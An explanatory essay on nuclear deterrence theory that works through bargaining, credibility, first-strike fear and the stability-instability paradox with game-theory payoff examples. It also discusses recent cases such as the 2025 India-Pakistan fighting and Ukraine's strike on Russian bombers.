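# Why Rational States May Go to War Despite the Risk of Retaliation

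## What nuclear deterrence assumes, and why war between rational states is a puzzle

Deterrence means dissuading a rival from an act by making it expect to be worse off for doing it. Nuclear deterrence tries to prevent an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nuclear powers have based their defence policies on this idea since the early Cold War. The usual argument is that a nuclear war would ruin both sides and no rational government starts a war that ruins its own country, so nuclear states that can retaliate will not attack each other.

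The conclusion does not follow, because rational states may still go to war if one of them doubts the threat of retaliation, if each fears that the other is about to strike, if holding back would not keep a state safe, or if a state values something more than its survival.

### Where the idea came from

In the first months after Hiroshima, many scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, saw the bomb as a weapon for aggressors because surprise and terror seemed inherent in it. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the Yale strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) replied that this is true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation. An attacker that must expect retaliation will lose its own cities hours or days after its victim does, and no victory is worth that. He concluded that the main purpose of the American armed forces, which had been to win wars, would now be to prevent them.

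Brodie thought that a good chance of retaliation, or even the attacker's belief in one, would be enough to deter an attack, and that it mattered little which side had more bombs. But Brodie also expected the bomb to encourage aggression wherever a state could use it without fear of a substantial reply, and so made guaranteeing retaliation the first task of American security.

That guarantee proved harder to supply than most people assumed. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued that deterrence depends on the force left after an attack. He was responding to the journalist Richard Rovere, who wrote in the late 1950s that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads with a missile for each, and the United States only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, aggression would tempt nobody but a lunatic. Wohlstetter replied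 that even if the ten bombers were dispersed to ten different points, each in a shelter that could withstand anything short of lying inside the bomb crater, a bomber would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it. He listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force must clear. It has to run safely and affordably through years of peace, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters or evacuation.

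### Punishment, denial and the secure second strike

A state can deter by punishment, which threatens to hurt the attacker, or by denial, which makes the attack likely to fail. Missiles aimed at a rival's cities are an example of punishment, and a well-defended border is an example of denial. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, connects the distinction with Snyder, an American political scientist. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) stresses that denial can work before any fighting, because it changes what the attacker expects to gain. It adds that a government can show off its defences in an exercise but cannot so easily show that it is willing to punish.

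Denial is of little use against a large nuclear attack, though. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling explained that two armies cannot both overcome each other, because the strength of one offsets the strength of the other. But one country's ability to hurt another does not reduce the other's ability to hurt it, so two countries may each be able to wreck the other even if neither can protect itself.

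A study by Glenn Kent, then an American brigadier general, reached a similar conclusion by comparing costs. Kent spent most of a year examining everything that might limit the damage from a Soviet attack, from missile defences to fallout shelters. Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* records the conclusion that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any such programme with a larger attack, for less money than the programme cost. American policy then put less weight on limiting damage and more on being able to strike back.

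A secure second strike is the ability to retaliate devastatingly even after being attacked first. Wohlstetter's definition, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases*, requires that this ability survive a well-coordinated surprise attack, so a state cannot count on the enemy making mistakes.

A nuclear force's ability to survive an attack depends on its size as well as on concrete silos and submarines. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) gives the example of a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to retaliate adequately, when each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the state starts with 200 missiles, the attacker must fire just over 200 to leave it with fewer than 100. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Larger arsenals on both sides can therefore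 make a surprise attack harder. Schelling thought the calculation too simple to justify an arms race, but it undercuts the assumption that fewer weapons always mean more safety.

Mutual assured destruction, or MAD, is the condition in which both sides have a secure second strike, so each can destroy the other no matter who strikes first. Two states with vulnerable forces can also destroy each other, but either could lose that ability if the other struck first. Schelling compared MAD to the old practice of exchanging hostages to seal a promise, except that modern weapons threaten a rival's population while it stays at home.

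### What "rational" means

Deterrence assumes a rational opponent, but a state is rational if it only chooses consistently in light of its own goals and beliefs, whatever those goals are. Schelling describes rational behaviour as resting on conscious calculation from an "internally consistent value system", and by "winning" he means gaining by one's own values rather than doing better than the adversary.

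The definition of rationality does not require a state to value survival above everything else. A government that would accept the loss of half its people to hold a sacred city can be entirely consistent, and threats against its people may not deter it. An inconsistent government that dreads war may be very easy to deter. Whether a rival is rational is therefore a separate question from whether it can be deterred.

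Schelling defended the assumption of rationality as useful for building theory, but left open whether the results would approximate real behaviour or caricature it. Governments depart from rationality in many ways. Their goals may conflict, their messages may get lost, or a committee may reach a decision that none of its members would have made alone. Such failures need no special explanation, but a war that happens without them is harder to explain.

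### Why war is a puzzle even without nuclear weapons

The political scientist James Fearon gave the problem its standard form in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). War destroys lives and wealth, and both sides know this beforehand. They could have reached whatever settlement the war produces without fighting, so the puzzle is why they don't agree on one in advance.

A simple example shows why war between rational states is a puzzle. States A and B dispute a province worth 100 points. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning, the winner takes the whole province, and each side loses 10 points by fighting. A can then expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 points from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. These total 80 points, 20 less than the province is worth, because war destroys the other 20. Any peaceful division that gives A more than 50 and less than 70 points leaves both states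 better off than fighting. A 60 to 40 split, for example, gives each state 10 points more than it can expect from war.

Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and c(A) and c(B) are the two sides' costs, all as fractions of the stake, the range runs from p − c(A) to p + c(B), here from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width is the sum of the two sides' costs. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, uses the same model to show that even a side that is certain to lose keeps some bargaining power. If A were certain to win, war would still bring it only 90 points, so B might keep a small part of the province because A would rather concede it than fight for it.

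Two familiar explanations of war now look incomplete. One is that states fight when they expect to gain more than they lose. A does expect a net 50 points from war, but it has no reason to fight when a treaty could bring it 60. The other is anarchy, the absence of a world government that could stop an attack. Anarchy explains why states are free to fight, but not why they would divide a province by war when a treaty could spare them the losses.

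The result rests on a few conditions. Both sides must lose something by fighting, both must recognise that there is one true chance of victory even if they estimate it differently, neither may prefer a gamble to a sure thing of equal average value, and the stake must be divisible. Fearon thinks leaders who love the gamble of war are rare, with Hitler a possible exception. Rational states then fail to agree on a deal within the bargaining range for two main reasons. The first is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side could not be trusted to keep it later. Fearon accepts indivisible stakes as a logical possibility but finds them a less convincing explanation.

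Nuclear weapons make war between rational states even more puzzling. If war would cost A 60 points and B 40, the bargaining range covers the whole province. Slantchev points out that once war is bad enough for both sides, any peace is better. A nuclear exchange would cost far more than that in most disputes. But if both sides would rather give up everything in dispute than fight, the model no longer indicates which should give way, and each has a reason to act as though it never would.

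The record so far fits the general expectation. *Conflicts that leave something to chance* starts by observing that peace has largely held between nuclear powers, though they have kept large conventional forces and gone through crises in which some showed restraint and others manoeuvred aggressively. In its model, states would not launch a strategic first strike over the disputed asset but might fight a conventional war over it, with some risk that the war turns nuclear. The peace so far could reflect effective deterrence, a fair amount of luck, or both.

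The historian Francis Gavin thinks the bargaining approach misleads people about war altogether. He argues in Engelsberg Ideas' *Why wars keep happening* that fear, honour and hatred drive states as much as interest does, and that many more disputes cannot be settled by compromise than the theory implies. Britain had only 80,000 soldiers on the Continent in the first weeks of the First World War and could have withdrawn them after the Battle of the Marne, letting the other powers exhaust each other. It raised a mass army instead, and won the war but lost its leading position in the world. Many experts weighed what Russia stood to gain and lose and concluded that its mobilisation against Ukraine in 2021 and early 2022 was a bluff.

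These cases are good evidence against analysts who assume that every state wants wealth and power in the usual proportions, but weaker evidence against the model itself. Fearon's cost terms measure the costs of war relative to the value of winning, so a state that cares intensely about a stake has low costs in this sense, however many people it expects to lose. The value of winning can include honour. This flexibility means the model predicts little until someone finds out what the state values, and if Gavin is right, the experts got that wrong in 2022.

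### Four payoffs and the temptation test

A bargaining range shows that some peaceful settlement is better for both sides than war, but not that either side will keep the peace when it could gain by a surprise attack. To judge that, we need to compare what a state gets in each of four situations. Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) provide a convenient model for this in *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*. In each period, two sides decide whether to stay peaceful or attack. Peace brings a small benefit and the game continues, while an attack by either side ends the game and starts a war.

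The table gives the payoffs for one of two similar rivals with secure arsenals. The numbers are invented, and only their order and relative distances matter.

| | Rival holds back | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | V = 100 (lasting peace) | S = −65 (struck first) |
| State strikes | F = −50 (strikes a peaceful rival first) | W = −60 (both strike at once) |

V is the total value of future peace, with later years discounted. If peace is worth 10 points a year and each year counts 90% as much as the one before, the total is 10 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 100. The three war payoffs are close together because both arsenals are secure. A state that strikes first suffers slightly less than one that waits, but retaliation still ruins it.

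The temptation test checks whether a state would gain by attacking a peaceful rival. Peace passes if V is at least F. Here V is 100 and F is −50, so it passes by 150 points. Chassang and Padro i Miquel prove that when both sides know all the payoffs, lasting peace is possible if and only if both meet this condition. W and S don't enter the condition because a state that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to consider being struck.

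Daniel Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, had worked with nearly the same comparison at RAND, setting the payoff of "no all-out war" against that of striking first. He treated the condition as necessary but warned that it was not sufficient. He also cared about the size of the gap between the payoffs of waiting and striking, because both can change. A lost limited war, a collapsing alliance or an uprising at home lowers the value of continued peace, and a weakness in the victim's retaliatory force raises the value of striking first. In the example, V would have to fall below −50 for attack to become tempting. A prosperous state in a quiet year is far from that point, but a government that expects to be overthrown is closer to it.

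The comfortable margin also depends on four assumptions built into the numbers. Anyone judging whether a particular rival can be deterred has to check each one.

1. The threat is believed. F is as low as −50 only because the attacker expects retaliation. If it thinks that the victim would hold its fire once its own cities were gone, F may rise above V. The threat then lacks credibility, perhaps undeservedly, since a government knows its own resolve better than its rival does.
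2. Neither side fears a first strike. A state collects V only if its rival holds back too. Once it doubts that, W and S matter again, and peace has to pass the fear test as well, which requires V − F to be greater than W − S.
3. Restraint is rewarded. Schelling observed that a threat of massive destruction may deter only when it comes with an implicit promise to spare an enemy who complies. Deterrence needs this assurance as much as it needs the threat, and because V adds up many years of peace, the rival must trust the promise for years ahead, which is where commitment problems arise.
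4. Survival comes first. The war payoffs are far below the peace payoff because the example takes national ruin to be worse than anything a state might lose by keeping the peace. A state with a stake that it will neither share nor give up may rank the two the other way round, and do so quite consistently.

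## Checking whether the threat of retaliation is believed

The worked example assumes that the victim of a first strike retaliates. But by the time the victim has to decide, retaliation can no longer protect it, and launching its surviving missiles would kill millions more people and probably bring another attack. An attacker might therefore expect the victim not to retaliate.

The attacker would have to be very sure that the other side won't retaliate, though. Suppose lasting peace is worth 100 points to the attacker, an unanswered first strike 120, and a first strike that meets retaliation −50. If r is the chance of retaliation, the expected value of striking first, F, is 120 − 170r, so peace is better whenever r is above 20/170, or about 12%. A government that has just lost its cities may well retaliate out of rage, or because its officers follow orders given years before. Even a doubtful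 threat can therefore prevent an all-out attack.

Threats to use nuclear weapons over something smaller are harder to believe. If a rival seizes a border province or attacks an ally, the threatening state still has its own cities, and it would lose them by carrying out the threat.

### Chicken

Strategists often compare such a dispute to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* sets out the version that strategists apply to two nuclear states. The numbers only rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

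| | B holds back | B presses its demand |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 (status quo) | 2, 4 (B wins) |
| A presses its demand | 4, 2 (A wins) | 1, 1 (war) |

A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium, the usual standard of rational play, if neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone. In Chicken, war is not an equilibrium, because either side would do better by backing down. The status quo is not one either, because if A is sure that B will hold back, A does better by pressing its demand. Chicken therefore gives rational states a reason to avoid nuclear war, but not a reason to keep the status quo.

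Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour base their criticism of classical deterrence theory on this result. The theory explains peace by assuming that each state is rational enough to back away from a ruinous war when its rival threatens it, but also expects its rival to be irrational enough to start that war. The political scientist Christopher Achen had already objected that the theory "necessarily assumes that nations are not always self-interestedly rational".

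The charge is strongest if the states play only once. Suppose instead that they play the same game every year, and a state that presses its demand must give way in every later year. Pressing then gets it 4 once and 2 every year after, instead of 3 every year. If next year counts at least half as much as this year, pressing gains nothing, and neither state has to make a suicidal threat to keep the peace. This reasoning applies to rivals who will have many small disputes of similar value, but not to a prize that a state can seize once and keep, which is the kind governments usually worry about most.

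### Threats that a state would rather carry out than drop

Zagare and Kilgour's alternative, perfect deterrence theory, requires states to choose rationally at every point in a game, including points they expect never to reach, so a state cannot rely on a threat that it would be foolish to carry out. In this theory, a threat is capable if carrying it out would leave the rival worse off than the status quo, and credible if the threatener would rather carry it out than concede. This definition of credibility is narrower than the ordinary one, which is how far the rival believes the threat. The two match only if the rival knows what the threatener prefers.

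In the basic game, a challenger decides whether to make a demand. If it does, the defender decides whether to concede or resist, and if the defender resists, the challenger decides whether to back down or fight. Zagare works through three versions, which differ only in what the two sides prefer.

| Version | Challenger's order, best to worst | Defender's order, best to worst | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
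| War does not hurt the challenger enough | defender concedes, war, status quo, backing down | status quo, challenger backs down, war, conceding | war |
| Neither side would fight | defender concedes, status quo, backing down, war | status quo, challenger backs down, conceding, war | status quo |
| Only the challenger would fight | defender concedes, status quo, war, backing down | status quo, challenger backs down, conceding, war | defender concedes |

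Each result follows from reasoning backward from the last step. When neither side would fight, the challenger would back down if the defender resisted. The defender knows this and would resist, so the challenger makes no demand. Deterrence works although the defender would never go to war. When only the challenger would fight, the defender knows that resisting means war, so it concedes, and the challenger makes its demand.

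A credible threat is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence, and a capable threat is necessary but not sufficient. Anyone judging a rival should consider its willingness to fight and how satisfied it is with the status quo, as well as the strength of the defender's threat.

The theory also implies that a threat can be too destructive. Zagare argues that once war would do the challenger more harm than the status quo is worth to it, extra destruction soon stops adding to deterrence and may make a defender less willing to fight for an ally. He therefore favours a modest arsenal over one that could destroy a rival many times over. *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter* (Preble and Ruiz, 2026) also rejects the case for seeking a larger or more advanced arsenal than a rival's, arguing that theories of nuclear superiority fail to account for nuclear crises.

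Zagare cites much evidence for the theory. Vesna Danilovic found in 2002 that a state's regional interests predicted whether it could protect others much better than its bargaining tactics did. Paul Senese and Stephen Quackenbush examined 2,536 settlements of conflicts between 1816 and 1992, and found that settlements imposed by one side lasted longer than negotiated ones, as the theory predicts. But these studies mostly test whether interests and satisfaction matter, and many rival theories also predict that they do. When states are unsure of each other's preferences, the theory's models usually have several equilibria, some peaceful and some not, so the theory can seldom rule out a war. This reflects how fragile deterrence is, but it makes the theory hard to refute.

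### How much risk a limited attacker will accept

An attacker does not need to know whether its rival would deliberately start a nuclear war. It needs an estimate of the chance that its attack will end in one. Suppose a limited attack brings a gain G if the fighting stays limited and a loss L if it turns nuclear, both compared with peace. If q is the chance of nuclear war, the attacker expects (1 − q)G − qL. This is positive when G is greater than q(G + L), so the attack pays if

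q < G/(G + L).

In the worked example, a war in which both sides strike is 160 points worse than peace. An attacker that hopes to gain 5 points would accept a risk of retaliation of up to 5/165, or about 3%. Most governments would probably consider national ruin a much greater loss than 160 points. If the loss were 1,000 points, the limit would fall to 5/1,005, or about 0.5%.

The threat can therefore deter an attacker that thinks retaliation is unlikely. A 1% chance of nuclear war is twice what this attacker would accept. According to CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control*, Denis Healey, a British defence secretary during the Cold War, thought that American retaliation had to be only 5% credible to deter the Russians, but 95% credible to reassure the Europeans. With a loss of 1,000, a 5% risk deters any attacker that hopes to gain less than about 53.

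An attacker can get around this test by taking a small piece of territory at a tiny risk, waiting, and then taking another. Ten attacks that each carry a 0.4% risk all pass, but together they carry a risk of about 4%. *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Bunn, 2026) makes a similar point about the long run, where even a one-in-a-thousand chance each year adds up to almost 10% over a century.

The formula also applies to the defender. If the province is worth 5 points to the defender and resisting carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, the defender is better off giving it up. An attacker that moves quickly can take the province before anyone resists, leaving the defender to decide whether to risk nuclear war.

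Nobody can estimate such small risks with much confidence. Chyba (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*, describes a study of almost 1,900 national security officials from 40 NATO allies and partners. When these officials said a statement was certainly true, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. A government that feels sure its attack will stay limited may be wrong far more often than one time in 200, but the formula still favors attacking because it uses the government's own estimate.

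### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling answered the problem of suicidal threats by arguing that a state can threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war, rather than threaten to start one on purpose. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would never choose nuclear war may still choose to raise the chance of one from zero to 1%. Once fighting starts, neither government fully controls it. A warning system may falsely detect an attack, a unit may misread its map, or a strike on a radar station may convince the enemy that its nuclear forces are the next target.

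A dispute then becomes a contest over who will accept more risk. If the defender values the province at 15 points and the attacker values it at 5, the defender will accept a risk of up to about 1.5% and the attacker only 0.5%. The defender can make the attacker withdraw by taking a step that raises the risk to 1%. This threat is believable because the defender would be better off carrying it out than giving up the province.

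Governments have deliberately raised the risk of nuclear war. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, according to Bunn, President Kennedy called for an option that would "visibly increase the risk of nuclear war". Chyba interprets Russia's decision to move tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus in the same way, since it added little to Russia's military capabilities but created another place where something could go wrong.

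Leaders may also accept far more risk than the formula allows. Bunn reports that Kennedy guessed the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis was one in three. By the formula, a state should accept that risk only for something worth at least half as much as avoiding nuclear ruin. Perhaps Kennedy believed backing down would have been nearly that bad, or perhaps his guess was too high. Either way, an analyst who put the American limit at 0.5% would have misjudged the crisis badly.

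Zagare is sceptical of the more dramatic forms of this strategy, such as a driver pulling off the steering wheel so that only the other driver can swerve. He cites several studies that found no support for such tactics in real crises, and argues that states do better by offering to cooperate if the rival does. The same credibility problem led strategists to what Arms Control Wonk (2017) calls "the rationality of irrationality", which includes pretending to be mad.

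The United States backed its promise to defend its allies with conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons, which gave it choices beyond "surrender or suicide", according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026). Because it was accepting danger for the sake of other countries, it also looked for ways to limit the damage it would suffer. Threats of limited action are easier to believe, but they can also tempt a leader to think that a nuclear war would stay small. Bunn lists this among the ways a leader might deliberately start a nuclear war, expecting a limited strike to prevent defeat and deter any further response.

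### Why states bluff

In a contest over risk, each side has to guess how much risk the other will accept, because resolve is private information of the kind Fearon described. If both sides knew each other's limits, the side with the lower limit would give way at the start.

Suppose a resolute defender would resist an attack, with a 10% chance that the fighting turns nuclear, while an irresolute one would give up the province. If we leave aside losses from conventional fighting, the attacker that accepts at most a 0.5% risk of nuclear war will attack if it thinks the chance of facing a resolute defender is below 5%. An irresolute defender therefore has reason to make the same speeches as a resolute one, and the attacker, knowing this, learns little from them. It learns more from actions that an irresolute state would be reluctant to take, such as stationing troops where they would have to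 fight.

Wars can start when an attacker misjudges whether the defender will retaliate. In one of Zagare's models, a challenger starts a crisis only if it thinks the defender will very probably give in, and resistance comes as a complete surprise. The challenger may then escalate because it still expects the defender to yield. Zagare explains the First World War this way. He thinks the Cuban crisis ended differently because Khrushchev came to believe, even before Kennedy announced the blockade, that the Americans would remove the missiles by force if necessary.

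Resolve also depends on who is in charge. In *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, Lauren Sukin and Samuel Seitz (2026) argue that individual leaders and public attitudes affect credibility, especially in democracies. Even a rival that has judged a government's resolve correctly may need to reassess it after an election.

Western governments faced this problem when Russia made nuclear threats over Ukraine. Chyba writes that they tested Russia's possible red lines by sending slightly more powerful weapons, or loosening the rules on their use, and watching how Moscow responded. If it responded only with words, they went a step further. This was a sensible way to learn about a rival that might be bluffing, but it could not show where the real limit was until somebody crossed it. In the autumn of 2022, the press reported that American intelligence thought the chance of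 Russian nuclear use might rise as high as 50%. According to Bunn, that estimate applied if Ukraine's counteroffensive threatened Crimea.

### The stability-instability paradox

If both sides have a secure second strike, neither has much reason to start a nuclear war, so each may feel safer starting a smaller one. Strategists call this the stability-instability paradox. The British writer Basil Liddell Hart stated the idea in 1956, and Glenn Snyder developed it in 1965.

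*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager, 2015) uses a model to show that rational states could go to war despite the risk of retaliation. Either of two states may start a conventional war over a stake worth 1 point. If one does, both decide at the same time whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The value of a first strike depends on how likely it is to win the war and how much damage the victim can still do.

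In an invented example, State 1 holds half of a stake worth 1. It would win a conventional war 70% of the time, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.1, so it expects 0.6 from war. A first strike is worth b − 10(1 − b), where b is the chance that the strike wins the war. If the other state's arsenal is secure and b is 0.55, a first strike is worth about −4, so State 1 can fight a conventional war without wanting to turn it into a nuclear one. If the other arsenal is vulnerable and b is 0.98, a first strike is worth 0.78, more than conventional war. Both states then expect a conventional war to turn nuclear, and neither starts one.

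The model has another equilibrium, in which neither side starts a conventional war because both expect it to turn nuclear at once. Kroenig and Trager set this aside because nuclear states have fought limited conflicts. The model therefore shows that the paradox is consistent with rational choice, but not that rational states must behave this way.

They then tested the idea on every pair of nuclear states from 1950 to 1992, counting each pair once a year. They called a pair stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Stable pairs had a militarised dispute in 10% of years, and unstable pairs in 4%. If stability made no difference, a gap this large would appear about four times in a thousand with 624 observations. After adjusting for trade, distance and other factors, they estimated that stability made a dispute about ten times as likely.

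The tenfold figure is very uncertain. The estimated yearly chance of a dispute rises from 0.05% for unstable pairs to 0.5% for stable ones, but the margin of error runs from almost zero to 0.4% for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 3.4% for stable pairs. There were only 46 disputes, and these include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. Frequent disputes may also lead pairs to build better missiles. Kroenig and Trager checked for this in two ways, one of which left out the United States and the Soviet Union and also India and Pakistan. The result held, but it still covers only a few countries over four decades.

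Earlier studies compared nuclear states with states that had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig and Trager cite Robert Rauchhaus's 2009 study as evidence that nuclear states have more disputes, but Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller challenged Rauchhaus's findings in 2015. How a state plans to use its weapons may also matter, and Brookings' *Nuclear credibility in theory and in practice* (2026) examines whether some American nuclear strategies have coincided with fewer crises than others.

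### When nuclear danger makes conventional war shorter

Peter Schram's model in *Conflicts that leave something to chance* (2025) includes the kind of accident Schelling described. The defender first chooses how strong to make its conventional forces. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give up. If they fight, an accident may turn the war nuclear at any time, so a longer war is more likely to turn nuclear. Schram assumes that evenly matched armies fight longest.

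Deterrence then works only if war looks bad enough to the challenger and the defender is willing to fight. The danger of nuclear war makes war look worse to the challenger but also makes the defender less willing to fight. Suppose the province is worth 5 points to each side, a war between equals lasts about a month, and each side would lose 1,000 points in a nuclear war and 2 points for each month of fighting. The table shows how high the defender's chance of winning a conventional war has to be.

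| Monthly risk of nuclear war | Chance needed to discourage the challenger | Chance needed for the defender to be willing to fight | Chance needed for deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 62.5% | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.05% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 42% | 58% | 58% |

A little nuclear danger lets the defender manage with weaker forces. If the danger grows slightly, the defender has to strengthen its forces again, because otherwise the challenger can take the province knowing that the defender will not fight. Schram finds that nuclear danger helps most when both sides value the territory highly, as with West Germany, and can do harm when both value it less, as in much of the Cold War outside Europe.

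In the model, nuclear danger always makes war less common. But some wars are avoided because defenders give up, so fewer wars do not necessarily mean better deterrence. The remaining wars tend to be shorter, and a state may shorten a war by using either less force or overwhelming force.

Schram suggests that this explains why the Soviet Union sent 30,000 troops to crush the Hungarian revolution in 1956 and finished within about a week, before the West could get involved. This is plausible, but the Soviet leaders may have thought that the West would stay out and acted quickly for other reasons. Schram also assumes in the model that a heavy first blow does not itself raise the risk of nuclear war, and says future work should examine this assumption.

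### What happened in recent conflicts

The standard example of the paradox is the 1999 Kargil war in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan fought a year after their nuclear tests. Scholars disagree about whether the weapons encouraged the war or only failed to prevent it. India fought to expel Pakistani forces from its side of the line that divides Kashmir but did not cross that line. The political scientist Robert Powell sees this as restraint caused by nuclear danger. The weapons may therefore have made Pakistan bolder and India more careful.

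In May 2025 the two countries went much further and attacked targets deep inside each other's territory. Bunn calls this the first large-scale aerial combat, with missile and drone strikes, between nuclear states. Albertson, Amato and colleagues report for the Atlantic Council that Pakistan's prime minister called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons. The United States helped broker a ceasefire, and the fighting soon ended.

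Both governments must have thought that the risk of nuclear war was low enough to accept, which fits the paradox. But the fighting stopped quickly, which fits Schram's model and Schelling's idea that fear of losing control restrains both sides. The conflict is strong evidence that nuclear weapons do not prevent large conventional attacks between nuclear states, but much weaker evidence about whether the attacks would have been larger or smaller without them.

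Ukraine's strike on Russian bombers in June 2025 tested a more specific threat, Moscow's warning that a conventional attack on its strategic forces could bring a nuclear response. Ukrainian agents hid drones in cargo trucks near air bases as far away as the Chinese border and launched them remotely through Russia's mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, they hit 41 aircraft and destroyed at least ten bombers. Russia responded with a conventional attack on Kyiv, using 400 drones and 40 missiles.

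Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the New START arms treaty, draws a broader argument from this strike in *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). She thinks the threat of nuclear retaliation is becoming a weaker deterrent, and also cites Iran's attacks on Israel and the fighting between India and Pakistan. Cheap drones and missiles let even weak states hit a nuclear power, which is unwilling to reply with its most powerful weapons. Gottemoeller wants nuclear states to spend more on denial, especially on defending their bases, and to stop making threats they won't carry out. She warns that such threats either weaken deterrence or put leaders under great pressure to escalate.

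Gottemoeller is right that Ukraine did not believe this particular threat. But Russia had said only that it could respond with nuclear weapons. The strike also left Russia's missiles and submarines intact, so it could still have retaliated against a nuclear attack. Ukraine was already fighting for its existence, so it had more reason to accept the risk than a state at peace would.

The behaviour of Russia and NATO suggests the opposite. Gottemoeller acknowledges that NATO increased its aid to Ukraine in careful steps and that Russia did not attack NATO territory, although it attacked Western weapons once they were in Ukraine. Each side has about 4,000 nuclear weapons, and both have wanted to avoid a direct fight. Chyba quotes Mark Bell's description of nuclear weapons as "a shield behind which Russia can engage in aggression", which suggests that Russia's threats kept NATO's forces out of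 the war but did not stop its aid.

Nuclear weapons may not be the only reason for this restraint. Russia would lose a conventional war with NATO, and its army was busy in Ukraine. Chyba also notes recent Russian incursions into NATO airspace and other harassment. He suspects that even the Russians may not know how much of their caution is due to nuclear weapons and how much to NATO's conventional strength.

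These cases suggest that a rival can believe one nuclear threat and dismiss another from the same government. Russia and NATO both acted as though a direct war could turn nuclear, while Ukraine correctly judged that Russia would not use nuclear weapons over the loss of some bombers. Someone judging a rival should therefore list the attacks it might make and estimate what it hopes to gain from each and how likely it thinks each is to cause escalation. Small attacks need the most attention, because the rival can be almost sure that nobody will risk a nuclear war to stop them. Forces that can defeat these attacks directly will do more than another nuclear threat.

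## Checking whether fear of a first strike could start a war neither side wants

A state that believes its neighbour would retaliate, and wants nothing the neighbour has, may still attack if it thinks the neighbour is about to attack. Schelling compared this to a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, or that the other expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first.

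In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether fear of a first strike could lead rational players, and not just nervous ones, into a war neither side wants. The answer depends on how well each side knows the other's situation and how much worse it is to be struck first than to fight on equal terms.

### The stag hunt and the security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) takes its example from Rousseau. A group of hunters surrounds a stag. If they all stay, they eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, he catches it, but the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, so nobody gains by leaving while the others stay. But a hunter who doubts the others will stay may do better to chase the rabbit.

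Two states are in a stag hunt if each ranks lasting peace (V) first, striking a peaceful rival (F) second, fighting a war that both start at once (W) third, and being struck first (S) last. Peace and war are then both Nash equilibria, because each state does best to do what it expects the other to do. If F were higher than V, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each side would want to attack even if it were sure the other would not. The temptation test rules that out, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the states will reach.

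States have more reason to doubt each other than hunters do, because a government that is content today may be replaced by one that is not. Jervis also describes a security dilemma, in which many steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and trade. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, while no British naval victory would bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis agrees that the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but thinks the British often overlooked how vulnerable their own fleet made Germany.

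Jervis thinks the severity of the security dilemma depends most on how much harm a state would suffer if it were exploited. A hunter who will starve without food tonight may chase a rabbit instead of helping his friends catch a stag, even if he trusts them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to reveal itself because the sea gave it time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and would have been in grave danger by the time one did, so it reacted to much smaller disturbances.

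### How much danger a peaceful state will tolerate

Let p be the chance that the rival strikes. A state that holds back expects (1 − p)V + pS, and a state that strikes expects (1 − p)F + pW. Holding back is better if (1 − p)(V − F) is greater than p(W − S), which means that

p < (V − F) / ((V − F) + (W − S)).

V − F is what a state loses by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, and W − S is what it loses by waiting when the rival attacks. The table applies the formula to the secure arsenals of the running example and to two pairs of rivals with vulnerable forces.

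| Forces on both sides | V | F | W | S | V − F | W − S | Highest chance of attack at which peace is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure arsenals | 100 | −50 | −60 | −65 | 150 | 5 | 97% |
| Vulnerable forces | 100 | 60 | 20 | −40 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Vulnerable forces, more weapons | 100 | 50 | 10 | −80 | 50 | 90 | 36% |

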